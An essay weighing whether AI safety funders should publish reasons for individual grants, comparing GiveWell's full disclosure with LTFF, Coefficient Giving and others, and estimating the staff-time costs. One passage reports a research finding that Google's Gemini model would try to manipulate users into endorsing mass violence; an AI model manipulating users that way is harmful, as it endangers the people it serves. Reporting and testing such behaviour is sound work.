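# Should AI safety funders publish detailed reasons for their grants?

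## What a grant rationale is and what AI safety funders publish

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Grants fund much of the work done outside AI companies, including at university laboratories and policy institutes and by individual researchers on six-month stipends. Funders choose among applicants largely on judgment because nobody can yet measure how much a given project lowers the risk. They differ considerably in how much of their reasoning they publish.

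People who have argued about this hold roughly three positions. Some think a funder should publicly explain every grant. Others favor selective openness, in which the funder explains its general strategy and some of its grants, and uses the staff time this saves to choose grants well. A third group sees no reason for AI safety funders to depart from the usual practice of foundations, which seldom explain individual grants.

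A grant rationale is a funder's published account of why it made a grant, including its doubts. It differs from a description of the project and from the best case anyone could make for it. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF, 2019) gave reasons for all 23 grants in its April 2019 round. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers who chose them, warned readers that there were more publicly defensible arguments for some of his grants than the ones he gave, because he had tried to report his actual reasons.

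Length is a poor guide to whether a text contains a rationale. In the same report, another manager, Alex Zhu, wrote several paragraphs on some of the independent researchers he backed, but nearly all of it described their projects and careers. He gave his reason in one sentence, which was almost the same for three people: their research directions were promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them.

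### Levels of disclosure

The lowest level is to publish nothing about an individual grant, which happens even at funders that publish a great deal. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a payout report, one of the LTFF's periodic publications on what it has funded, and covers sixteen months of grants. For the fifty-two grantees who had asked for no public report, it gives only their number and their combined funding of $1.41 million. The fund had introduced this option by the time of *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021).

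A grant listing gives the recipient, the amount, the date and a short purpose. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its 2025 listings include $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for "AI Trends and Impacts Research", with a label for the focus area. Most entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) give the purpose as "General support". The announcement covers $34.33 million in recommendations made to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

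One sentence is enough to give a reason for a grant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* is a public log of grants by regrantors, people who get a budget from the Manifund platform to spend on their own judgment. One of them, Richard Ngo, gave $100,000 to Apart, a group that trains new AI safety researchers. His whole comment is that a culture of hands-on experimentation is probably the best form of outreach and that Apart had done it really well. Readers with a different view of outreach can see from this where they disagree with him.

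A rationale of one paragraph has room for evidence. For example, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, explained a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI by citing the group's earlier finding that Google's Gemini model would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for similar tests for the European Union's AI Office.

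A full rationale also includes the grantmaker's doubts, which can change how readers interpret the grant. In 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are formal ways to say how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka liked that Turner read the mathematics, published early and sought criticism. But under the heading "Potential concerns", he wrote that he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems. He relied on other researchers who thought better of the work, and without them he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not one of that size. He asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction, which is very likely how someone who saw only the project's title and the amount would have taken it.

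Some funders go further and publish scores or working notes. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report shows that four of six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for the researcher John Wentworth, one scored it lower and one did not score it. In the April 2023 report, Linchuan Zhang published notes from March 2022 on a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. He added in June 2023 that he had become more confused about the grant's value.

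Funders least often publish information about the applicants they declined. LTFF gave only its acceptance rates for the period to April 2023, which were 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% excluding those it rejected at first sight. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Neither funder named the applicants it turned down.

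A funder can meet a higher level without meeting the ones below it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators work on separate panels, and the fund publishes the amounts each panel recommended, which most funders keep private. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old AI safety organization, one panel recommended $46,000 and another recommended $1,561,000. The fund also explains in detail how its algorithm combines the evaluators' preferences, but it gives no reasons for the individual amounts, so outsiders can't tell why the two panels differed.

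### The same grantee in 2019 and 2023

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received LTFF money under both styles of reporting. Habryka's entry for the 2019 grant, $39,000 for his videos, begins with Miles's own account of his aims, chiefly to show technically minded young people that the field is real, full of open problems and hiring. Habryka's first reason for the grant was that he knew of no one else who had invested seriously in getting better at video. He also noted that Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views on his own channel and often passed 100,000 on Computerphile, a computer science channel. Miles presented AI safety as a technical problem, kept it out of politics, and talked to researchers about which ideas needed better explanations. The entry also records a disagreement over Miles's earlier request for money to make videos for a project called RAISE. Habryka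 was skeptical of what RAISE was building and thought Miles had better uses for his talent, though the grant left him free to continue that work.

In March 2023 the fund granted Miles $54,962. The entry for the grant lists his name, the amount, the month and the purpose, "Funding for additional fellows for the AISafety.info Distillation Fellowship", and briefly describes the website as a single point of access to the subject. The fund keeps entries of this kind in EA Funds' *Grants Database*, a searchable record of 1,591 grants by LTFF and its sister funds.

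A skeptic reading the 2019 entry can look up the view counts, ask how many viewers went on to do research, or argue that Habryka overrated video. The 2023 entry gives only the purpose of the grant, so the skeptic has to guess why the fund thought it worth making. By then short entries were the norm, and Bergal and colleagues wrote longer explanations for only 15 of the fund's 327 grants. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) had said they were writing shorter entries because they were making more grants and had too little staff time.

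### Whose money it is

A funder's obligation to explain its grants depends first on whose money it spends. Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. They can ask the staff why a grant was made, so publishing the reasons adds little to their control. Anyone else's claim to an explanation rests on the funder's influence. A researcher rejected by the largest funder may have few other places to apply, and a smaller donor would like to know what that funder will leave unfunded. These are reasons to publish, but they are weaker than an obligation to the people who supplied the money.

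The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled many people's donations and let its managers choose the grants. Donors gave before anyone had picked the projects, so most of them relied mainly on published reports to find out what they had funded and decide whether to give again. The managers ended the fund because of this relationship with donors. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they explained that donors had trusted them in particular, and that a new team under the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned. Some donors didn't depend on the reports. Open Philanthropy, for example, supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022 and was a large enough donor to ask the managers directly.

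GiveWell, which evaluates charities mostly in global health, advises members of the public, who decide for themselves where to give their money. Its reasons are therefore a large part of what it offers, which helps explain why it publishes them at such length.

The same organization can have more than one of these relationships. EA Funds, which ran LTFF, reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which makes the largest private funder a client of the public adviser. The Alignment Project doesn't fit neatly into any of the three descriptions. Its £27 million comes from the British state and a coalition of partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so it answers to both taxpayers and companies with an interest in the results.

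### Who reads the reasons

Anyone can read a published rationale, whoever it is meant for. In the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one donor was glad to see the decisions behind grants that their "(tiny) donations" had funded, and another reader said the write-ups helped in predicting what future donations would support. A third commenter asked how often grants for retraining led to useful work, and said other grantmakers wanted to know too.

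Applicants read grant reports for signs of what a funder likes. In 2019, Habryka included a lot of background in his entries so that people, including applicants, could better understand his future decisions. Applicants can also read too much into a report. Asya Bergal, who chaired LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, warned alongside her 2023 entries that a grant from either funder, or a published reservation about it, did not indicate an applicant's chances with the other.

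Critics look for a gap between the reasons and the fund's stated purpose. A commenter asked what a $10,840 workshop on consciousness in present-day AI systems had to do with the long-term future or with extinction. The commenter could challenge a specific reason because the manager, Caleb Parikh, had published one, a worry that people might mistreat such systems out of ignorance. Opponents, by contrast, want the funder's whole program to fail, so a frank list of a grantee's weaknesses is useful to them whether or not the grant was good.

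### Practice in late 2026

Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* records the closing of two pooled funds, LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. EA Funds replaced LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 and described the new fund as transparent by default. Its staff plan to list public grants in the existing database and publish quarterly reports with totals and a few representative write-ups. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. The first report is due before the end of the year.

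Grantmaking.ai, a newer project, makes information public before anyone decides on a grant, rather than afterward as is usual. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) described a public database of AI safety projects seeking funding, with trust signals, and a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Applications to that round are mostly public, and other users can comment on them.

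| Funder | Source of the money | What it publishes about its grants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | Title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, as in the 2025 listings of Open Philanthropy |
| LTFF (closed August 2026) | Pooled donations | Past payout reports, from one line to several pages per grant; entries in the database of EA Funds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, in the 2025 round | Amount per recipient and per panel, short purpose, most evaluators' names, the method of allocation |
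| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises; a pooled fund | Emerging Challenges Fund closing, according to Giving What We Can |
| Manifund | Budgets held by regrantors | Regrantor, project, amount and month for every regrant; the regrantor's own comments on many of the larger ones |
| grantmaking.ai | One donor, in the first round | Most of each application, with users' comments; some sensitive details stay private |
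| Alignment Project, UK AI Security Institute | Government, companies and philanthropies | Full list of awardees, general selection criteria, number of applications, descriptions of three projects |

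## The view that every grant should be explained: GiveWell

GiveWell explains its grants more fully than the AI safety funders described above, and some donors who want more openness in AI safety see it as a model. GiveWell approved 131 grants to 69 organizations in the year to January 2026, and it expects to publish a page explaining its reasons for every grant it recommends.

### The charge of arrogance

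Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for full disclosure in a December 2007 GiveWell blog post, *Transparency, measurement, humility*. He wrote that when he saw large foundations make multimillion-dollar decisions and keep their data and reasoning confidential, all he saw was "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time".

The argument behind the insult is that deciding where to give takes many judgment calls and several kinds of thinking, so even a very able person will get some of it wrong. Outsiders know things the funder doesn't, but they can correct its reasoning only if they can see it. A funder that keeps its reasoning private is therefore acting as if outsiders had nothing to add. For example, Karnofsky thought Bill Gates would gain from more outside perspectives, however smart he was.

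Commenters on the post disputed the inference that a foundation's privacy showed arrogance. One pointed out that Gates already had advisory boards, staff and conversations with many experts, so a foundation can hear criticism without publishing anything. Another expected an open invitation to bring in so many scams and so much bad advice that sorting through them would not be worthwhile. Karnofsky conceded that he had overstated his point and that Gates was a particularly bad example, though he still thought a foundation that rich could afford to do the sorting. He also said that he had put too much weight on feedback, and that secrecy also kept individual donors from learning from what foundations knew.

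Given these concessions, a funder's fallibility is a reason to seek criticism, and publishing is one of several ways to get it. Publishing adds criticism from people the funder did not choose. This may matter more in a small field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that its program officers were sometimes friends with many of the people best suited to be its advisers and grantees, and that this put it at risk of being in an intellectual bubble.

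### What GiveWell publishes

GiveWell (2024) distinguishes transparency (making information available) from legibility (making a decision easy to understand and to agree or disagree with). A public spreadsheet that no outsider can follow is transparent but not legible. GiveWell therefore published full, simplified and summary versions of its cost-effectiveness analysis for a 2023 grant to the charity Malaria Consortium.

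GiveWell's current policy is in *Our Approach to Transparency*, last updated in January 2024. Since 2023, grant pages have included a summary of what the grant does, the key assumptions, the cost-effectiveness estimate and the largest sources of uncertainty. GiveWell publishes pages for small grants too, including one of $13,580 to the University of Warwick. Statements of fact carry links or footnotes, and GiveWell tells readers to assume that a statement without one has no further support. This rule is useful because it helps readers quickly tell sourced claims from opinions.

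GiveWell also explains some of its refusals. When it stops looking at a program after a first review, it publishes a short note on why, as it did for secondary school vouchers. When it substantially revises a review, it keeps the old one online, so readers can see what changed. Grantees can read and respond to the reasoning behind their grants, and in 2022 GiveWell ran a contest for outside critiques. It publishes the agendas, minutes and documents of its board meetings. It also keeps a public list of its mistakes and says it has especially tried to include those that might make donors reconsider giving to it.

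GiveWell's written exemptions apply to its board records. It redacts these to protect the confidentiality of staff, job candidates, donors and others. It may also redact sensitive or legal matters, and anything else that would be burdensome to share and of little benefit. It may withhold a whole document if preparing it would take significant staff time for limited benefit. It tells readers when it has redacted or withheld something.

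The main limit of GiveWell's grant pages is delay. In November 2025, GiveWell counted 22 pages that were unpublished more than three months after it had approved the grants, including eight that were more than six months old. GiveWell made a $96 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which supplies mosquito nets, in December 2024, and Clark (2025), in *Against Malaria Foundation*, announced the page to GiveWell's mailing list a year later, on December 23, 2025. The page, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, opens with a note that it reflects GiveWell's views at the time of the decision and leaves out the cuts the United States had since made to its foreign aid. The note is honest, and the page preserves the original reasoning for anyone who wants to judge it, but it was not much use to a donor deciding where to give in 2025.

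GiveWell has fallen further behind on publishing its reviews of whole programs. It reported in 2018 that the vast majority of those it had done since early 2016 were still private, because it had prioritized assessing new opportunities over preparing old work for publication. It has published more since, but still lists this as an ongoing failure. *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) reports that GiveWell had 60 researchers by May 2026, and few AI safety funders have nearly that many.

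### Spot-checking

Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, doubted that any reader checked even the majority of GiveWell's claims, but he argued that readers didn't need to. They can pick a claim that looks unlikely and follow the links until the reasoning behind it is clear. Some readers do this often, others do it a little, and the rest rely on what those readers tell them.

A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that one claim in twenty on a page is unsound. If readers check *n* claims at random, the chance that they find at least one unsound one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 64% for twenty checks and 95% for sixty. GiveWell can't know which claims readers will choose, so it has to hold all of them to the same standard. For most pages in 2014, a staff member who hadn't written the page went through its statements before publication. Real readers may do better than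 chance, since they go for the claims that look wrong. But the calculation assumes that a checker can recognize an unsound claim and will tell others about it. It also doesn't cover omissions, because readers have no footnote to check for something the page leaves out.

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and pay part of the cost of distributing them. It published the grant page, *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), in August. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths and estimates that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, compared with its funding bar of 6 times. Under the heading "How we could be wrong", it worries that other funders will cut their own malaria spending in response, that AMF has never managed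 the delivery of a campaign on its own, and that more frequent campaigns could overburden the national malaria program.

Some claims on the page are easy to check. GiveWell puts the cost at about $6 for each additional net, although $276 million divided by 92 million nets is $3. GiveWell explains in a footnote that it thinks people would not have received about 46 million of the nets otherwise, and dividing by that number gives $6.

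GiveWell's claim that the grant would stay above its funding bar in most plausible scenarios also looks weaker after a check. In a footnote, GiveWell gives the 25th percentile of its estimates as 5.4 times the benchmark, below the bar of 6. By its own analysis, there is more than a one-in-four chance that the grant falls short. "Most" is still accurate, but many readers would have guessed a smaller risk.

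GiveWell's blog post from the same month, *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, has a section headed "Nets significantly reduce child deaths in DRC". The details are in GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*. Children born in the year after a net campaign had mortality 1.3 percentage points lower than children born just before it, a fall of 16%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3 (p = 0.107), so this estimate alone is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A joint test on all the groups of children born after a campaign is significant (p = 0.021). The two descriptions of the method also don't quite match. In the post, GiveWell compares households on either side of provincial borders, while in the footnote it compares children born at different times within each province. Perhaps it ran more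 than one analysis.

None of this defeats the case for the grant. GiveWell takes its main estimate of how well nets work from a systematic review of studies in several countries, and it has hired an independent researcher to replicate the Congo analysis. But a reader who knows some statistics can find in a few minutes that the heading overstates the certainty of the result under it, and spot-checking is meant to catch such problems.

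Readers also could not check the whole case for the grant, even with GiveWell's level of disclosure. When the grant page appeared, the Congo analysis was unpublished, as were five of the twenty documents in the page's list of sources, and GiveWell was still finishing its in-depth report. GiveWell's statement that AMF is a welcome and constructive partner in the country is based on private conversations with the national malaria program, the main organization that delivers the nets, and the Global Fund, the largest funder of malaria work.

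### Writing as a check on the funder

Karnofsky also argued that writing for the public improves the funder's own thinking. Drafting takes a lot of time, but he counted much of it as refining and checking GiveWell's views, and grantees often corrected the staff on key points when discussing drafts. GiveWell has since written that formally writing up its research and seeking feedback has "on occasion" changed its conclusions. This is GiveWell's own account, and GiveWell doesn't say exactly how often this happened.

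It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from publishing, since writing a memo only for colleagues still forces the author to set out an argument. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had once used a single write-up to recommend a grant internally and explain it publicly. It then separated the two and used the internal write-ups to document and track its thinking. Publication may still add something, because grantees and strangers notice errors that colleagues miss, and people tend to be more careful when strangers will read their work.

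These benefits also depend on when the writing happens. Four footnotes on the page for the $276 million grant cite comments that AMF sent on a draft in mid-August, three months after GiveWell approved the money. Corrections at that stage improve the page and perhaps the next grant, but come too late to change the decision. GiveWell now requires researchers to have a first draft of the page when they ask for approval. It introduced the rule to publish faster, but the rule also makes researchers write out the public case before the grant is approved.

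### From malaria nets to AI safety

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, supplied $212 million of the $276 million for the nets, with funds from Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2026). GiveWell published its reasons for recommending that grant and its worries about it, while Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants get only brief listings. Since the money comes from the same source, the difference must be due to GiveWell's role or the kind of grant.

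In 2016, Karnofsky cited two differences between GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. GiveWell advises the public, whereas Open Philanthropy's mission was to give as effectively as it could and share what it learned. GiveWell also looks for grants it can justify with information anyone can see and verify. Open Philanthropy had dropped this requirement so that it could consider riskier grants with larger possible gains, and its view of the risks from AI drew on many long conversations with experts.

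The difference in role doesn't excuse pooled funds, because their donors also rely on published reasons. But nearly all AI safety funders lack the kind of evidence GiveWell has. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a researcher's stipend prevented, as surveyors can count child deaths before and after a net campaign, so the grantmaker's real reason may be that the applicant was impressive in conversation.

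GiveWell selects grants partly because it can explain them, so its success in explaining them is only weak evidence that AI safety funders could explain grants chosen in other ways. A duty to explain could also change which grants a funder makes. Open Philanthropy feared that its staff would anticipate the public write-up and avoid grants with a complex case that was hard to summarize. To reduce this risk, it had program officers write for their colleagues and other staff adapt the result for the public. If that works, the risk is a reason to keep the public write-up separate from the decision, but only a weak reason not to publish one.

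Defenders of full disclosure can reply that a funder can publish an uncertain judgment and label it as one. GiveWell has never claimed that its decisions follow from data alone, and its policy is to publish its intuitions and judgment calls so that others can criticize them. Karnofsky wrote in 2014 that GiveWell took care to make clear whether it believed something on solid evidence or was guessing. Open Philanthropy thought something similar was possible even for its riskiest grants. It aimed to tell readers the main pros and cons, the most important premises, the process it had followed, and how they could reach a confident view of their own. It could not document the years of conversations behind the views of Chloe Cockburn, its criminal justice program officer, so it explained what part her views played and why it had chosen her. Habryka did much the same in his 2019 entry on Alex Turner.

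I think this reply is right about whether such grants can be explained.

A funder can publish a private impression as a reason for a grant. But readers can't check a private conversation as they can a cited source, so the write-up lacks much of the credibility that GiveWell gets from spot-checking. Open Philanthropy conceded that its write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give people who didn't already trust it enough reason to believe what it wrote.

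A funder could earn that trust through a record of judgments that turned out well. GiveWell follows up on past grants in what it calls lookbacks, the subject of its webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). Donors to AI safety have looked for something comparable. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a given organization would reduce the risk of extinction, and said that even quite rough ones would help. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes a week spent trying to evaluate AI safety nonprofits, which turned up more than fifty, too many to cover in one go. It suggests copying early GiveWell's habit of learning in public.

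Forecasts are one way to make a judgment checkable later. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding at the end of July 2026, each at three levels of donation (nothing, part of the funding goal, or all of it). For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the question is whether a leading AI company or a government AI safety institute will document using those tools in an official model evaluation, which anyone can look up later. The organizers left out proposals that did not suit this kind of outcome and noted that it fits community resources and awareness-raising projects poorly. Even for Transluce, a company could use the tools without becoming safer, so a good record on such questions would show only that a funder can predict adoption, which is part of what its donors want to know.

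## The view that only some grants should be explained, and the cost of staff time

Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, published in-depth write-ups of most of its grants in its early years. When it didn't publish one, it linked to a standing page of reasons. Writing clearly took scarce staff time, and some grantees were uncomfortable with what the staff wanted to share. The staff also wanted to be able to skip a write-up occasionally without the omission looking extremely unusual.

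### The 2016 policy

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. It would still write up many of them, especially those that best represented its thinking and strategy or that readers might find interesting. Most other grants would get a database entry with the recipient, the amount, the date and a link to the relevant focus area. In rare cases, Open Philanthropy would delay publishing even that entry, mainly when opponents might use it.

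It kept most of its other practices, and still planned to publish the reasoning behind each focus area, an annual review, posts about large changes in its thinking, and notes from some conversations with experts. It would also share more with particular people it trusted to keep the information confidential. Karnofsky expected it to keep publishing far more than other funders did.

He also stopped using the word "transparency" where he could, because he thought it suggested completeness, and preferred "openness" and "information sharing". He admitted that the staff had confused two ideas. Open Philanthropy still believed that philanthropists should discuss their reasoning, results and mistakes in public, but it no longer aimed to make the reasoning behind every decision clear enough for outsiders to understand and criticize.

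The argument relied on Open Philanthropy's mission, which, unlike GiveWell's, was not to advise the public. Karnofsky thought outsiders learned mostly from understanding how the staff thought and why they had made their major choices. Outsiders could then decide whether that style of reasoning appealed to them. He believed Open Philanthropy could get essentially all of this benefit without explaining each grant.

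The mission alone can't account for the change, though, because Open Philanthropy's older page gave the same mission, in almost the same words, as background for its practice of writing about each grant. Karnofsky's view of the costs and benefits had changed. Grants had become harder to explain, some of the work had become controversial, and he saw few helpful comments from the general public.

The argument is also stronger for some readers than for others. A philanthropist looking for ideas can learn a lot from ten well-chosen write-ups, but they don't help someone who doubts a particular grant unless that grant is among the ten. And because the staff choose which grants to explain, readers can't assume that the reasons for the others are as good.

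### From detailed write-ups to single paragraphs

Karnofsky described the immediate changes as relatively minor, but the write-ups later became much shorter. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, looked up the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas as of February 2024. These grants averaged $14.2 million. The main text was a single paragraph for 23 of them, and the average was 2.5 paragraphs. (Grilo left out standard lines, such as the name of the grant investigator, and counted a bulleted list as one paragraph.)

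Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces such a paragraph for a January 2025 grant of about $1.04 million to ARENA, a program that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI alignment. The paragraph is a grant listing written in full sentences. It gives the amount in pounds and dollars, describes the program in one clause, and mentions an earlier grant and the focus area. It includes no reason for choosing ARENA over other training programs and no doubts about it.

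In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's director of communications explained that the "Open" in its former name stood for openness to many causes and for unusual transparency. In the early days, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. As the organization grew, "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well". It still prioritized openness and sharing its reasoning, but as part of a broader set of values rather than the centerpiece of its identity. The main reason for the name change, however, was that the organization now worked with many donors besides Good Ventures.

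Openness is still one of the four values in Coefficient Giving's *Operating Values*. Its new website replaced the central grants database with a page for each fund, each with its own featured grants. In March 2026, the AI fund's page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, reported a total of more than 480 grants and had a section for featured ones.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who funds the field, counted 226 AI safety grants from 2025 on the fund pages and estimated their total at $400 million. Its compiler could not find out how much Coefficient Giving gave in unlisted AI safety grants, so readers don't know what share of the program the listed grants make up.

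The 2026 policy therefore keeps the part of the 2016 policy about strategy but much less of the part about individual grants. Karnofsky had promised detailed write-ups of many grants, but a reader in 2026 is more likely to find a sentence or two about a grant in a post on another subject. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's update on the growth of its grantmaking, mentions more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and cites its record of pioneering important research agendas, such as AI control. The same update announces the organization's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, which is led by Geoffrey Irving and aims to scale up rigorous alignment research.

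### What a write-up costs

Karnofsky's best-known figure for the time explanation takes is the more than 70 hours he spent writing and revising two blog posts in 2016 on why the risks from advanced AI were an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. Many other people also spent time on them. Even so, the posts gave only a broad outline of the case, and he didn't think they justified the conclusion as thoroughly as GiveWell justified its top charities.

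The figure shows that explaining a contested cause to strangers takes a lot of staff time, but it is weaker evidence about how long it takes to explain a grant. The posts made the case for a whole field, in which the organization now expects to spend over $1 billion in 2026, and 70 hours is very little for a decision of that size. A funder also has to make the general case only once. Each grant page can then link to it and explain only why the funder chose this grantee, project and amount.

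Each page also takes staff time. Karnofsky wrote in 2014 that pages needed fact-checking to protect the organization's reputation, and that some took weeks or months to get from draft to publication. The organization later separated its internal and public write-ups. This saved the program officers' time, and Karnofsky thought it made the organization more efficient overall, but each public version now needed additional staff. According to a standard line that Grilo found on the grant pages, the investigator had reviewed the page but not written it, and the grantee's staff had reviewed it too.

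Publication can also create work afterward. In the comments on Grilo's post, MathiasKB, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought them pretty good, predicted that if it published them all, someone would find factual errors that any expert could have caught. Others would call the work irresponsible and ask why nobody had answered the criticism, and a later post would cite the affair as evidence that the movement's leaders were incompetent. MathiasKB wanted the analyses public, but thought that removing the errors beforehand wasn't worth the effort. If so, a funder that publishes has to spend time either polishing an analysis more than the decision required or defending it later.

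Another commenter, Jason, replied that nobody had to publish the full analysis. A five-paragraph summary presumably contains the most important claims, so an error there is more likely to matter than an average error in a thirty-page document. If even a few of the errors would have changed whether or how much the funder gave, reducing them would be worth the effort.

Publishing reasons may also save some time. David T, another commenter, expected clearer criteria to reduce applications for projects Open Philanthropy was very unlikely to fund, saving time for both applicants and staff. No one in the discussion had measured this saving, and estimates of the time write-ups take usually leave it out.

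### The Long-Term Future Fund's choice

LTFF had far less staff time than Open Philanthropy. Its managers typically worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund alongside other jobs, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. In 2020 LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average grant stayed between $30,000 and $40,000 while the number of grants rose almost eightfold.

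As chair, Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports because she felt evaluating applications was overwhelming the fund. She hoped individual managers would still publish reports on their own, but in hindsight she thought it was obvious that they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged them. Several people told her they were disappointed.

Bergal described the decision as a choice between two ways for the fund to do good, "contributing to the epistemic commons" and making more good grants. Published reasons add to the epistemic commons, the stock of knowledge and argument that everyone in a field can draw on. She had always found the case for more grants stronger for LTFF in particular. She thought publishing less to make more grants was a good trade, but saw room for disagreement and regretted that the fund had published so few reports.

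Her reasoning depends on what the managers would otherwise have done with the time. LTFF was slow to respond to applicants, with a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, and some waited much longer. Many applicants were individuals who needed to know whether they could pay their rent while they did research. A manager who spent a weekend writing up the previous year's grants would have kept some of them waiting longer.

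Bergal's argument is weaker for a funder with full-time staff and larger grants. EA Funds has given the Transformative AI Fund a full-time head and is hiring a full-time program officer. But the fund started with about $1 million, so its staff have not yet had to handle several hundred grants a year while writing their quarterly reports.

### When a rationale pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the grant. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that a rationale takes *h* hours at a price of *w* dollars an hour, and that it sometimes leads to a correction that raises the value of a grant of *V* dollars by a fraction *g*. The rationale pays for itself if the chance of such a correction is at least

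*p* = *hw* / *gV*.

Suppose a rationale takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $2,000, and a correction prompted by publishing it would raise the grant's value by half. On a $30,000 grant, the correction would be worth $15,000, so the rationale is worth its cost if the chance of a correction is at least about 13%, or one in seven or eight. On a $3 million grant, the correction would be worth $1.5 million, so the chance needs to be only about 0.13%, or one in 750.

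On the same assumptions, writing rationales would have taken a much larger share of LTFF's resources than of Coefficient Giving's. At 20 hours each, rationales for LTFF's 263 grants would have taken 5,260 hours. A manager working ten hours a week for fifty weeks would have had 500 hours in the year, so the fund would have needed more than ten such managers doing nothing else. At $100 an hour, the rationales would have cost $526,000, nearly 6% of the money granted. Rationales for Coefficient Giving's 226 public AI safety grants in 2025 would have taken 4,520 hours, a little more than two full-time jobs in a staff that *AI safety funder bulletin* puts at about 70. They would have cost about 0.1% of the money granted.

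The calculation counts only corrections to the grant itself, not what donors, applicants and other funders learn from a rationale. If it included those benefits, a lower chance of correction would justify the staff time. The calculation also depends on the correction arriving while the funder can still act on it, which is plausible for a grant paid over three years or one up for renewal, but less so for a six-month stipend.

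### The true price of an hour

If a grantmaker would otherwise have investigated another grant, an hour of their time should be valued by the grants that go uninvestigated, rather than by their salary. Several people at or near Coefficient Giving argued in 2026 that this loss was very large. lukeprog (2026), who leads one of its AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

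In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He also reported that, in two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals get rejected or wait too long, mostly because there were too few grantmakers to evaluate them.

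Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations to save time, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It still called staff time the main limit on scaling its impact.

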